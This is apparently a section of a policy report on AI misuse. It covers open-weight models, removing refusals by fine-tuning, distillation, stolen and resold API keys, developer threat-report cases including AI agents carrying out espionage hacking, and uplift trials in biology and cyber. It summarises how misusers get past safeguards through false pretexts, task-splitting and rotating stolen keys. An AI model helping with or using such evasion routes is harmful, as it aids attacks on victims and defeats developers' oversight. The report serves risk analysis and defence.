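An attacker who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to steal the weights but gives up some capability. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by a little less than a year. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites China's embrace of open weights as one reason researchers see the gap between Chinese and American AI closing.

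A lag of several months can mean a large gap in ability when models improve quickly. AISI found that models could complete 9% of its apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later, a gain of about 20 percentage points a year. If progress was steady, a model one year behind would have completed about 30% when the leader completed 50%. The lag also gives a rough date for when restricted abilities will become public. If open models stay less than a year behind, one that matches the Mythos Preview of April 2026 should be available for download before April 2027.

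Open models also refuse less, even before anyone tampers with them. In September 2026, the company Scale AI tested six models for hacking misuse with 1,849 human-written prompts, which covered eight kinds of attack and 20 ways of coaxing a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The open model with the most violations produced them on 44% of the prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16% and the best two were below 1% (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*).

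At those rates, someone sending prompts like Scale's would need two or three tries on average to get a usable answer from the open model, and more than 100 from either of the two best models. The test used single prompts, so it doesn't show what a patient attacker could get in a long conversation. The judge also didn't check whether the attack code worked. A weaker model that answers readily may still be less useful to a skilled hacker than a stronger one that has to be tricked. But closed models ranged from under 1% to nearly 16%, so closed weights alone don't make a model refuse.

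### Removing the safeguards, and trying to make them last

Refusals cost little to remove. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did it for less than $200 with a single graphics processor. Their version of Meta's model refused about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests and kept its general abilities. Larger models need more hardware, but once one person has modified a model, others can use it. The 44% in Scale's test is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum for what an open model will do.

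A developer about to publish weights should therefore ask what the model could do after a capable attacker had retrained it. OpenAI tried to find out in 2025 for its open model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they had it practice on security puzzles as an agent. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level that OpenAI treats as high risk. Compared with other open models, it may have added slightly to biological capabilities, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier in either field. OpenAI used these findings in deciding to release gpt-oss.

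This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it assumes the attacker will remove them. It has two weaknesses. Attackers can keep working on published weights for years with methods and tools that didn't exist at release, so the most that OpenAI's researchers could achieve in 2025 isn't an upper limit on what attackers could do. The test also compares the model with other open models, and that baseline changes over time, as it does for the jailbreak scales.

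Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported that models trained against simulated attackers kept their safeguards through hundreds of steps of further training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) then showed that modest changes to the attack could defeat defenses of this kind. A defense that works only against the attacks its designers tried is of little use here, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are out.

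Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data looks more promising, at least in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text relevant to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier defenses could withstand. The filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. To restore the knowledge, an attacker has to collect the missing material and train the model on it, which takes some of the expertise the attacker wanted the model to supply.

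The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering protects less against an attacker who can find the right documents. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might work out more of what its training data left out. Filtering out hacking knowledge would be harder to do without losing legitimate uses because, as Oathout and colleagues note, defenders need the same knowledge and tools as attackers. A model that had never learned how break-ins work would be little help in preventing them.

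Developers can no longer see how a model is used once it is public, but other companies may be able to. NTIA, a US government agency, observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, where legal requests to take them down are more likely to succeed. An attacker who needs the strongest open model may have to rent machines from a company that can refuse to serve them. No such company can intervene when a small model runs on a home computer, and small models are also improving.

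### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model gains some of the first model's abilities without the developer needing access to the first model's weights. It doesn't necessarily gain the safeguards, since the developer chooses which answers to train it on.

US security agencies say that six companies in China used distillation to copy Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Copying could also become cheaper. The security firm Xint found a flaw in how OpenAI's systems compact long sessions, which let its researchers move a model's reasoning from one model to another. Townsend (2026) warned in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*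 that the flaw might help competitors, because a record of how a model reached its answer can teach more than the answer alone.

Distillation costs little compared with theft. At RAND's estimate of running costs, producing ten billion tokens of answers for a copier would cost $50,000. Even if the developer charged 20 times that much, the copier would pay $1 million, a tenth of a category 4 budget. The copier also has to pay to train the second model and needs a good model to start from, so distillation suits AI companies far better than terrorists or criminals.

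Distillation gives an attacker less than theft does. The copy is usually weaker than the original, and the copier can only train it on answers the guarded model gives. If classifiers block questions about dangerous biology, those answers won't be in the training data. But general skill in programming and reasoning does carry over, and much of it is useful for hacking. The larger effect on misuse may be indirect, because if a company distills a closed model and then publishes the weights of its copy, anyone can download some of the abilities that the original developer was guarding.

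Defenses against distillation are similar to defenses against jailbreaks. A developer can check who its customers are, limit each account's requests, and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. RAND lists a per-account request limit among its SL3 measures. Account monitoring therefore protects a model's abilities from being copied as well as blocking individual harmful requests. A company that budgets for misuse and theft separately can easily miss this.

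### What closed developers can still prevent

Open models set a minimum for what attackers can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 2% chance of carrying out an attack without AI, 5% with the best open model, 6% with the best public closed model after a jailbreak, and 9% with an unreleased model that it would have to steal. Perfect prompt safeguards would lower the group's chance from 6% to 5%, and perfect security would keep it from reaching 9%, but neither could affect the three percentage points that the open model adds.

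On those numbers, theft protection is worth more for each group that could steal a model, but far fewer groups could do so. The gaps also differ between fields. If open developers filter out dangerous biology but leave hacking skills in, the gap between an open model and a jailbroken closed one will be bigger in biology, so guarding the closed model will be worth more there.

The gaps also close over time. If open models trail by nine months, a stolen model gives its thief an advantage for about nine months, after which everyone has something similar. Protecting the weights delays attackers by about that long. For software, the delay helps if defenders use it. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable tool. The same delay helps less against a biological weapon, because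 there is no equivalent of a quick software patch.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that this focus on keeping AI from bad actors concentrates power in a few companies and distracts from strengthening the systems they might attack. The second point is persuasive for hacking. If an equivalent open model is less than a year away, a utility that hasn't fixed its systems by then will be exposed however well Anthropic guards its weights. The restrictions are still useful because they give the utility that time to do the work, but a single leak like LLaMA's would end the delay for everyone.

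## What misusers of AI are seen doing

Almost everyone caught misusing a closed AI model reached it through the ordinary interface. The main evidence is threat reports, in which developers describe people they have banned. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides research on misuse into three stages: plausibility (whether a model can help with a given harm at all), performance (how well it helps), and observed use (whether people use it that way in practice). Timm and colleagues' jailbreak prices are mostly evidence of plausibility, and tests of how much ability a jailbroken model keeps are evidence of performance. Neither can show observed use, but threat reports can.

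### Thirty-seven cases

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers December 2025 to August 2026. It describes 37 cases, not counting companies that copied Anthropic's models by distillation. Ten involved surveillance and related spying, nine covert political influence, six hacking, six conventional weapons, five biology and one a dating scam. The table sorts them roughly by who was responsible.

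| Who used Claude | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies, state-linked institutions and people working for them or aligned with them | 21 | Russian spies, Chinese police, scientists in state research programs |
| People with a political cause | 4 | A lone hacktivist, an Iranian opposition movement in exile |
| Thieves and fraudsters | 4 | Data thieves, the studio behind the dating scam |
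| Companies selling influence or surveillance | 3 | An advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites |
| Other or unclear | 5 | Freelance drone engineers, a hacking group that included two students |

Some of these labels are debatable because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether someone worked for a government or only shared its aims. Anthropic also doesn't claim that the scientists in the biology cases meant harm.

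Misusers' skill varied by field. The people in the biology cases were working scientists, and those developing weapons already had the expertise and the hardware. In surveillance, Claude more often supplied a missing skill. One operator aligned with the Chinese government knew no Arabic, but used Claude to write to potential informants in Syria in the local dialect and translate their replies. In hacking, Anthropic concludes that a sophisticated attack no longer implies a sophisticated attacker. Similarly, in its study of 832 banned accounts, the most dangerous users stood out more for how they organized AI to carry out an attack than for Anthropic's rating of their technical skill.

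The next table counts the routes. A case can appear in several rows, and the numbers are minimums because Anthropic doesn't describe everyone's methods.

| Route | Cases |
|---|---|
| Disguising the purpose, or splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces | 8 |
| Hiding the user's location | 8 |
| Attacking with stolen access keys | 3 |
| Using resold or relayed access | 3 |
| Running another model on the actor's own machines | 3 |
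| Using a universal jailbreak | 0 |
| Stealing weights | 0 |

Many misusers got help without having to trick the model. A Kenyan operator asked for political tweets in batches of 50 that would look like spontaneous comments. Claude refused when Iranian security units openly asked it to profile people or write propaganda, but it often helped them build surveillance software, since a request to fix a browser extension looks like ordinary programming. Another Iranian user made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. It refused less consistently when the same person later spread the work over smaller sessions.

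The absence of universal jailbreaks from these cases doesn't show that such jailbreaks are hard to find. Someone who can get enough help by rewording a request has no reason to spend 100 hours on a better method. Misusers who would need a universal jailbreak want the most heavily guarded help, such as with biological weapons, and are probably a very small share of the total.

None of the 37 cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful hacking tasks. That may be part of the reason, but Fable 5 was open to the public for only about two of the nine months, and Mythos never was.

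OpenAI's cases involve similar methods but a different mix of harms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two scams, four covert influence operations and one operation that targeted individuals. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a campaign built around a fake think tank. The company also banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Cambodia that month, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* added one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. Of these 11 operations, seven were influence campaigns and three were scams.

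Most of these groups already had a working operation and added AI to it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) made this point about earlier cases, such as a scam network that used AI to work faster and make fewer mistakes. In the Russian operation of October 2026, much of the fake research center's published work came from local employees who apparently did not know who they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). If AI only speeds up work that people could already do, it can add little to their capabilities even when they use it every day.

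### Stolen and resold accounts

Criminals now trade in access to AI models. Some steal access keys from companies that leave them exposed in apps or public code. Brokers buy the keys and pass them to resellers, who sell cheap access and switch to a new key when the old one stops working. A stolen key hides the thief's identity and leaves the owner with the bill. Anthropic points out that it also has resale value.

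In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, news media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist rotated among the keys so that the traffic blended in with that of the real owners, and breached at least 14 of 42 targets. With Claude's help, the hacktivist also built a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement, and loaded it with tens of millions of stolen or leaked records. The keys gave free, anonymous use of Claude, but the harm depended on what Claude would do for anyone who asked in the right way.

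Resellers make it harder for a developer to know who its users are. One account that Anthropic investigated relayed requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In about an hour, one customer had Claude draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. A developer that checks the account holder's identity learns nothing about these customers, and it can't easily tell which requests came from the same person.

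Buyers of resold access also take risks. One group advertised discounted access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. A would-be attacker who pays for a strong model may get a weak one, and the seller may keep a record of every question.

Another criminal, a Russian speaker who had previously extorted hotel-booking and financial companies, wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. This person attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and stole keys from at least one, but tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased model and failed each time. Of the 37 cases, this one comes closest to the more expensive routes. It shows that some criminals will work hard to get a stronger model, although this person wanted access to the model, not a copy of its weights.

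Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which sees the problem from the victims' side, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September on November 24, 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It also said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Anthropic likewise found no hacking case that depended on an entirely new technique. If that continues, victims can prevent much of the harm without knowing which model the attacker used. This matters because no developer can block open models.

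### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. The hackers told Claude that it was working for a security company testing its clients' defenses, and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent out of context. Neither step required the model's weights or a secret technique.

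Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, as AI CERTs notes. The human operators chose the targets and approved a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work. Some researchers were cautious about the whole account because outsiders could verify little of it.

The 90% figure measures the share of the work Claude did, not how much it raised a break-in's chance of success. If every step takes a person equally long, a team that does only a tenth of the steps can run ten times as many operations. The increase would be smaller if the steps left to people were slower than the rest, and choosing targets and checking results may well be. In the formula for expected harm, this kind of help mainly raises the number of attempts. The state behind such a team could probably have carried out any one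 of these break-ins without AI.

By September 2026, Anthropic was finding the same approach in every class of hacker it investigated, from spies to lone individuals, partly because free software now reproduces much of what the 2025 group had built. A state that could have paid for a far more expensive route needed only a false pretext, and people with much less money could copy the method once it was public.

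### Boko Haram and a lone bomber

Most of the cases that AI developers report concern spying, theft or propaganda. Evidence about people who want to kill comes mainly from other sources. The most detailed source is a study of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who held 57 interviews with 27 former members (HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*). They told her that both of the group's main factions used AI to help with weapons, planning, security and reviewing past missions. One former fighter explained the appeal by saying, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy" (Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026)).

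Boko Haram used publicly available chatbots. Arise News lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, and reports that members disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that foreign operatives trained members on laptops with software that hid their location and encrypted their data. The factions had specialized AI units and taught their members how to get around safeguards. An organization that trains its members has to find a working pretext only once, and can then teach it to the rest. Jailbreaks shared online spread in a similar way, but a developer reading public forums would not find a pretext that was taught privately.

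The study's 27 interviewees had left the group and were speaking from memory, and nobody could compare their accounts with the chat records. The interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner, so they describe models older than today's. They also can't establish how many attacks would have failed without AI. But they revealed misuse that the developers hadn't made public, by a group that is willing to kill large numbers of people. The Decoder reports that some former members said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, though its use of AI remained conventional.

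A lone attacker may ask even simpler questions. On January 1, 2025, a US soldier blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, including to ask about explosives. OpenAI said the model had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity. OpenAI has an interest in playing down ChatGPT's role, but if its account is right, ChatGPT added almost nothing to what he could already do, and blocking the answers would probably not have stopped him.

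Government tests suggest that chatbots can offer more than that. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that in November the US Government Accountability Office got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, this establishes plausibility. Measuring performance would require comparing those plans with what the same people could have written using a search engine.

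CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorists will keep relying mostly on commercial and open-source tools, and that the effects will build up gradually. The Boko Haram interviews fit that forecast. They also suggest that a cheap attack route can still require organization, since the factions set up units and training to make good use of products anyone can open in a browser.

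### What people do after a refusal or a ban

Some of Anthropic's cases suggest that blocked misusers can turn to other models. In May 2026, its classifiers blocked a request involving a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. In response, the platform's developers began using other companies' models for biology questions that Claude would refuse, and wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Anthropic banned all the accounts involved, but the operator was back within days.

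Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's stronger safeguards kept this work on two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models had mainly given clerical help with data, study design and writing. The classifiers reduced what the researcher gained from AI but didn't stop the project.

Bans alone may achieve less against anyone who can get more accounts. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Anthropic's models, but the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Few criminals have Alibaba's money, but resellers offer replacement accounts on a smaller scale.

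These cases aren't enough to estimate *d*, the share of blocked attackers who succeed by another route. Anthropic notices people who come back, but it can't distinguish someone who gave up from someone who switched to a downloaded model. The cases suggest that the most useful evidence about displacement may come from several companies comparing what happens to the same users after a ban.

### What the record leaves out

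A developer's count of published cases depends on how much misuse it can detect and on what it decides to publish:

published cases = actual cases × share detected × share published

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people misuse a closed model and another 1,000 misuse downloaded open models. The closed model's developer detects 10% of the first group and publishes a fifth of those cases. The public record then contains 20 cases of closed-model misuse and none of open-model misuse, although the two are equally common. Even the three cases in which people ran models on their own machines became known only because those people were also using Claude.

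AI developers detect careless misusers more easily than careful ones. Anthropic notes that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, while sophisticated misusers can make each request look legitimate. Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations it identified after tips from OpenAI and from researchers investigating Russia's Wagner group, which shows that a developer can miss things that others see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that misusers sometimes use different AI models at different stages, so each company may see only part of an operation, and that part may look harmless.

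The way companies choose which cases to publish adds another bias. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, and that they aren't typical. A company may also prefer to publish cases in which it stopped someone, or ones that support a policy it favors. The biology cases led Anthropic to argue for restricting advanced biological help to approved users, which may be right but is also a position on how it should sell its product. But Anthropic also published several failures of its own safeguards, which a company concerned only with its image would have left out.

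These biases probably explain why influence operations make up seven of OpenAI's 11 cases but only nine of Anthropic's 37. People may use ChatGPT and Claude differently, but the companies' investigators also look for different things. Neither list is a reliable guide to what share of all AI misuse is political.

Sources outside the companies partly correct for this. The NCSC hears from victims and Juelich spoke to users, so both could learn of misuse that no developer had detected. They also have gaps, since victims don't always know that an attacker used AI, and the most committed fighters don't leave their groups and so aren't interviewed. But all of these sources describe people using cheap access to ordinary models, and that agreement is stronger evidence than any one company's count.

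### What the record can rank

The record supports a rough ranking of routes for common harms, with ordinary requests and false pretexts first. Stolen or resold accounts are a well-established way to make those requests anonymous. Open models are already important in hacking, judging by the NCSC's report, but nobody knows how important. Universal jailbreaks appear to be rare, and none were found in the 37 cases. In a random sample, that would suggest a true share below about 8%, by the rule that Timm and colleagues used for their price limits. But these cases aren't a random sample, so the true share could be higher, particularly among people careful enough to avoid detection.

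Ranking harms by how often they appear would be a mistake, because one case of data theft can do more damage than several propaganda campaigns that hardly anyone sees. Anthropic rated the reach of eight of the influence operations it reported on a six-level scale. Four were in the lowest two levels, and only one, which broadcast through a radio station in the Central African Republic, reached the fourth. The fake think tank that OpenAI reported also seems to have reached few people. The data thieves, by contrast, took more than a terabyte from a single technology company, including millions of payment card records.

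The record can't rank weight theft against prompt-level attacks, because developers can't see what anyone does with stolen weights.

Evidence of observed misuse is also nearly useless for estimating the rate of catastrophes that have never happened. If attackers had access to capable AI models for two years and caused no catastrophe, we could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.5 a year. Even an alarming rate of one catastrophe every ten years would produce none in a two-year period about 82% of the time. For such events, developers have to rely on evidence of plausibility and performance, and on judgments about who would want to cause them. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* tries to make those judgments testable with nine predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack might happen. Nobody can score most such predictions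 until an attack occurs, but recording them now will make it harder for anyone to claim wrongly afterwards that they had ranked the threats correctly.

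## Which attackers could cause a catastrophe

No AI-enabled catastrophe has happened yet, so the choice between guarding prompts and guarding weights depends on who could cause one. Two arguments give opposite answers. The argument for putting prompt-level attacks first is:

1. Most people who want to kill on a mass scale have little skill and little money.
2. An AI model can supply the knowledge they lack.
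3. Once someone shares a jailbreak, all of them can use it.

A single jailbreak could then make thousands of people dangerous who would otherwise have failed. The argument for putting weight-level attacks first is:

1. A catastrophe takes money, materials and a team.
2. Organizations that have these can also steal a model or adapt an open one.
3. Anyone who holds the weights is free of the developer's safeguards for good.

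If this is right, prompt safeguards mostly stop people who were going to fail anyway.

The arguments differ most over whether a lack of knowledge is what holds back would-be mass killers. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, separates how far knowledge is the limiting factor for a given weapon from how much of that knowledge a model can provide. In one experiment, two physicists designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature alone. Getting the nuclear material is harder, and a chatbot can't provide it. Many ingredients of chemical and biological weapons are easier to get, but the laboratory work is difficult and can endanger the people doing it. Outside hacking, a model's help seems most likely to matter for these weapons.

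### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can make up for missing laboratory skill. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received any instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI.

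The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Multiplying the 6.6% rate by that interval gives a success rate with AI of about 1.6% to 17%. The capability gain, *g*, could therefore be anywhere from −5 to nearly +11 percentage points.

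So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A new trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

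People with AI tended to do better on most of the other measures. About 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without AI, and they did it about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. In an analysis added afterward, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

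The gain is much larger when novices work entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, though people with and without AI scored about the same on a long-form virology test. Carrying out an experiment takes different skills from answering a question, as Hong and colleagues saw in their laboratory. Both groups in their study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy after watching it. The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner may not be able to recognize these errors.

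The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to buy materials, and didn't have to combine the steps into one project. But they could work only during the sessions, about 156 hours in all, and a determined attacker could spend far longer. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell AI models, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board. However, the researchers registered their main measure in advance and graded samples without knowing who had used AI, so a funder's interests had little opportunity to affect the result.

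How far these results apply to the models of late 2026 depends on why AI helped so little. Better models should make fewer errors in sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology systems already make far fewer. Novices are also getting better at using AI. A lack of hand skills is harder to overcome, though a model that can diagnose a failed experiment would help novices learn faster. CNAS has warned about that capability, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). The 1.42 figure is therefore an estimate for mid-2025 and probably too low for today, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst case. The trial is better evidence that a high score on a biology test overstates what a beginner can do in a laboratory. That should still hold for newer models, although the gap may be smaller.

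### What money and organization can do

The most relevant historical case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Aum had trained chemists, its own laboratories and, by most estimates, hundreds of millions of dollars. It also tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but those attempts had no confirmed victims. Money, materials and a team therefore clearly aren't sufficient for a catastrophe, though they may be necessary.

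State programs have been much bigger. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people. But its size is weak evidence of how small a team could cause a catastrophe, because a state wants weapons that it can store, deliver reliably and use in a war, while a terrorist group may need something to work only once. The size of the Soviet program does suggest that states with large programs have little need for a chatbot's advice on known weapons.

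Aum's failures in biology give some support to the worry about prompt-level attacks, although Aum was nothing like the lone novice that worry usually involves. The cult had money and buildings but lacked expertise. A model can supply some of that expertise, and people with scientific training can use it better than beginners can. Hong and colleagues suggest this as a reason AI sped up the work of trained researchers in other studies but did little for the novices in their own. The largest capability gain may therefore go to groups that have some trained people but lack the specific expertise they need.

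Most people who want mass harm are probably unskilled, but whether they are the main danger also depends on how much AI raises each person's chance of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that without AI, 1,000 unskilled people each have a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, or about 1% together, and that one well-funded group also has a 1% chance. If AI multiplies the group's chance by 1.5, it adds 0.5 percentage points. If AI multiplies each novice's chance by 1.4, it adds 0.4 points in total, slightly less than the group's increase. If it multiplies each novice's chance by ten, it adds nine points, 18 times the group's increase. The laboratory trial favors the smaller multiplier for mid-2025, but it isn't conclusive because it didn't measure anyone's chance of causing a catastrophe.

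Some of the groups in between are fighting wars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* concludes that more non-great-power conflicts would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. It divides that harm into the number of attempts, their success rate and their severity. Its most confident conclusion is that success rates would rise as AI capabilities spread and AI helps attackers plan. Its conclusions about the number of attempts and their severity are less certain, and those about biological attacks are the least certain.

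### Help for novices and help for experts

AI developers draw a similar line between attackers in their safety frameworks. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process using laboratory equipment without human help. OpenAI writes that its models were approaching the High level in June 2025, and that it responded by strengthening safeguards, expanding tests and bringing in outside experts.

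Anthropic's thresholds once separated people with a basic technical background from state programs that already have expert teams. They now separate known weapons from novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, for known weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

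Anthropic treats its models as able to help people make known weapons, although the best trial found no significant benefit to novices. This is partly because the trial used older models. Anthropic also applies a different standard of proof. It first activated its stronger protections in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that a model had this ability, and a trial whose interval reaches 2.62 doesn't rule that out either.

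Definitions like OpenAI's leave a gap. A model might do little for beginners and invent nothing new, yet help a partly trained team make a known weapon. Such a model wouldn't clearly meet either definition, although a group like Aum might gain more from it than anyone else. Developers could test for this by repeating the laboratory trial with people who have a science degree but no experience of the particular techniques.

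### How much skill a cyberattack still takes

A model can carry out a hack itself, whereas in biology a person has to do the work the model describes. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the strongest evidence of this so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building with a security firm. AISI's earlier networks contained a weak route for models to find, but this one had none. AISI told the models to gain administrator control of the part of the network that held the company's research, and no human guided them further.

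| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its networks before. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, so its failure rate under the same conditions is unlikely to be above about 22%. At the Google salary used earlier to price expert labor, $168 buys about 40 minutes of a security specialist's time.

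However, the conditions favored the models. Zorz (2026) lists AISI's caveats in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. No security team was watching for intruders. One of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. AISI still regards the result as a minimum, since better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve a model's performance.

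AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but its setup suggests that if a model needs only a goal, the attacker doesn't have to know how to hack. They would still have to choose a target, stay hidden, and turn control of a network into the damage they want, and AISI tested none of these steps. The last step is a large one if the aim is to kill people, because administrator control of an office network doesn't hurt anyone by itself.

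The attacker also needs the model without its safeguards, which AISI had switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI released the model with tighter cyber safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to approved security specialists, with monitoring. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for hacking. One of its criteria for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal. Unlike the biology thresholds, this criterion includes nothing about the user's skill.

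For hacking, then, the scarce resource is shifting from skill to access, and criminals in late 2026 mostly didn't have that access. When Britain's NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that November, it said the tools involved gave typical attackers no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). After the Zero Energy test, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which warns that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organization. The two statements are compatible because the NCSC's November statement describes what criminals were doing with the tools they could get, while AISI's test shows what they could do with the best model and no safeguards. Safeguards and the security of the model's weights account for much of the difference.

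### Who can get a model without safeguards

A public jailbreak helps some attackers more than others because some attacks take much longer. If the developer patches it within ten days, novices who spend eight weeks in a laboratory lose it early in the project and have to find another. An attack like the one on Zero Energy takes less than a day, so it could be over before the developer notices the jailbreak. The argument that one jailbreak helps every attacker is therefore stronger for hacking than for biology.

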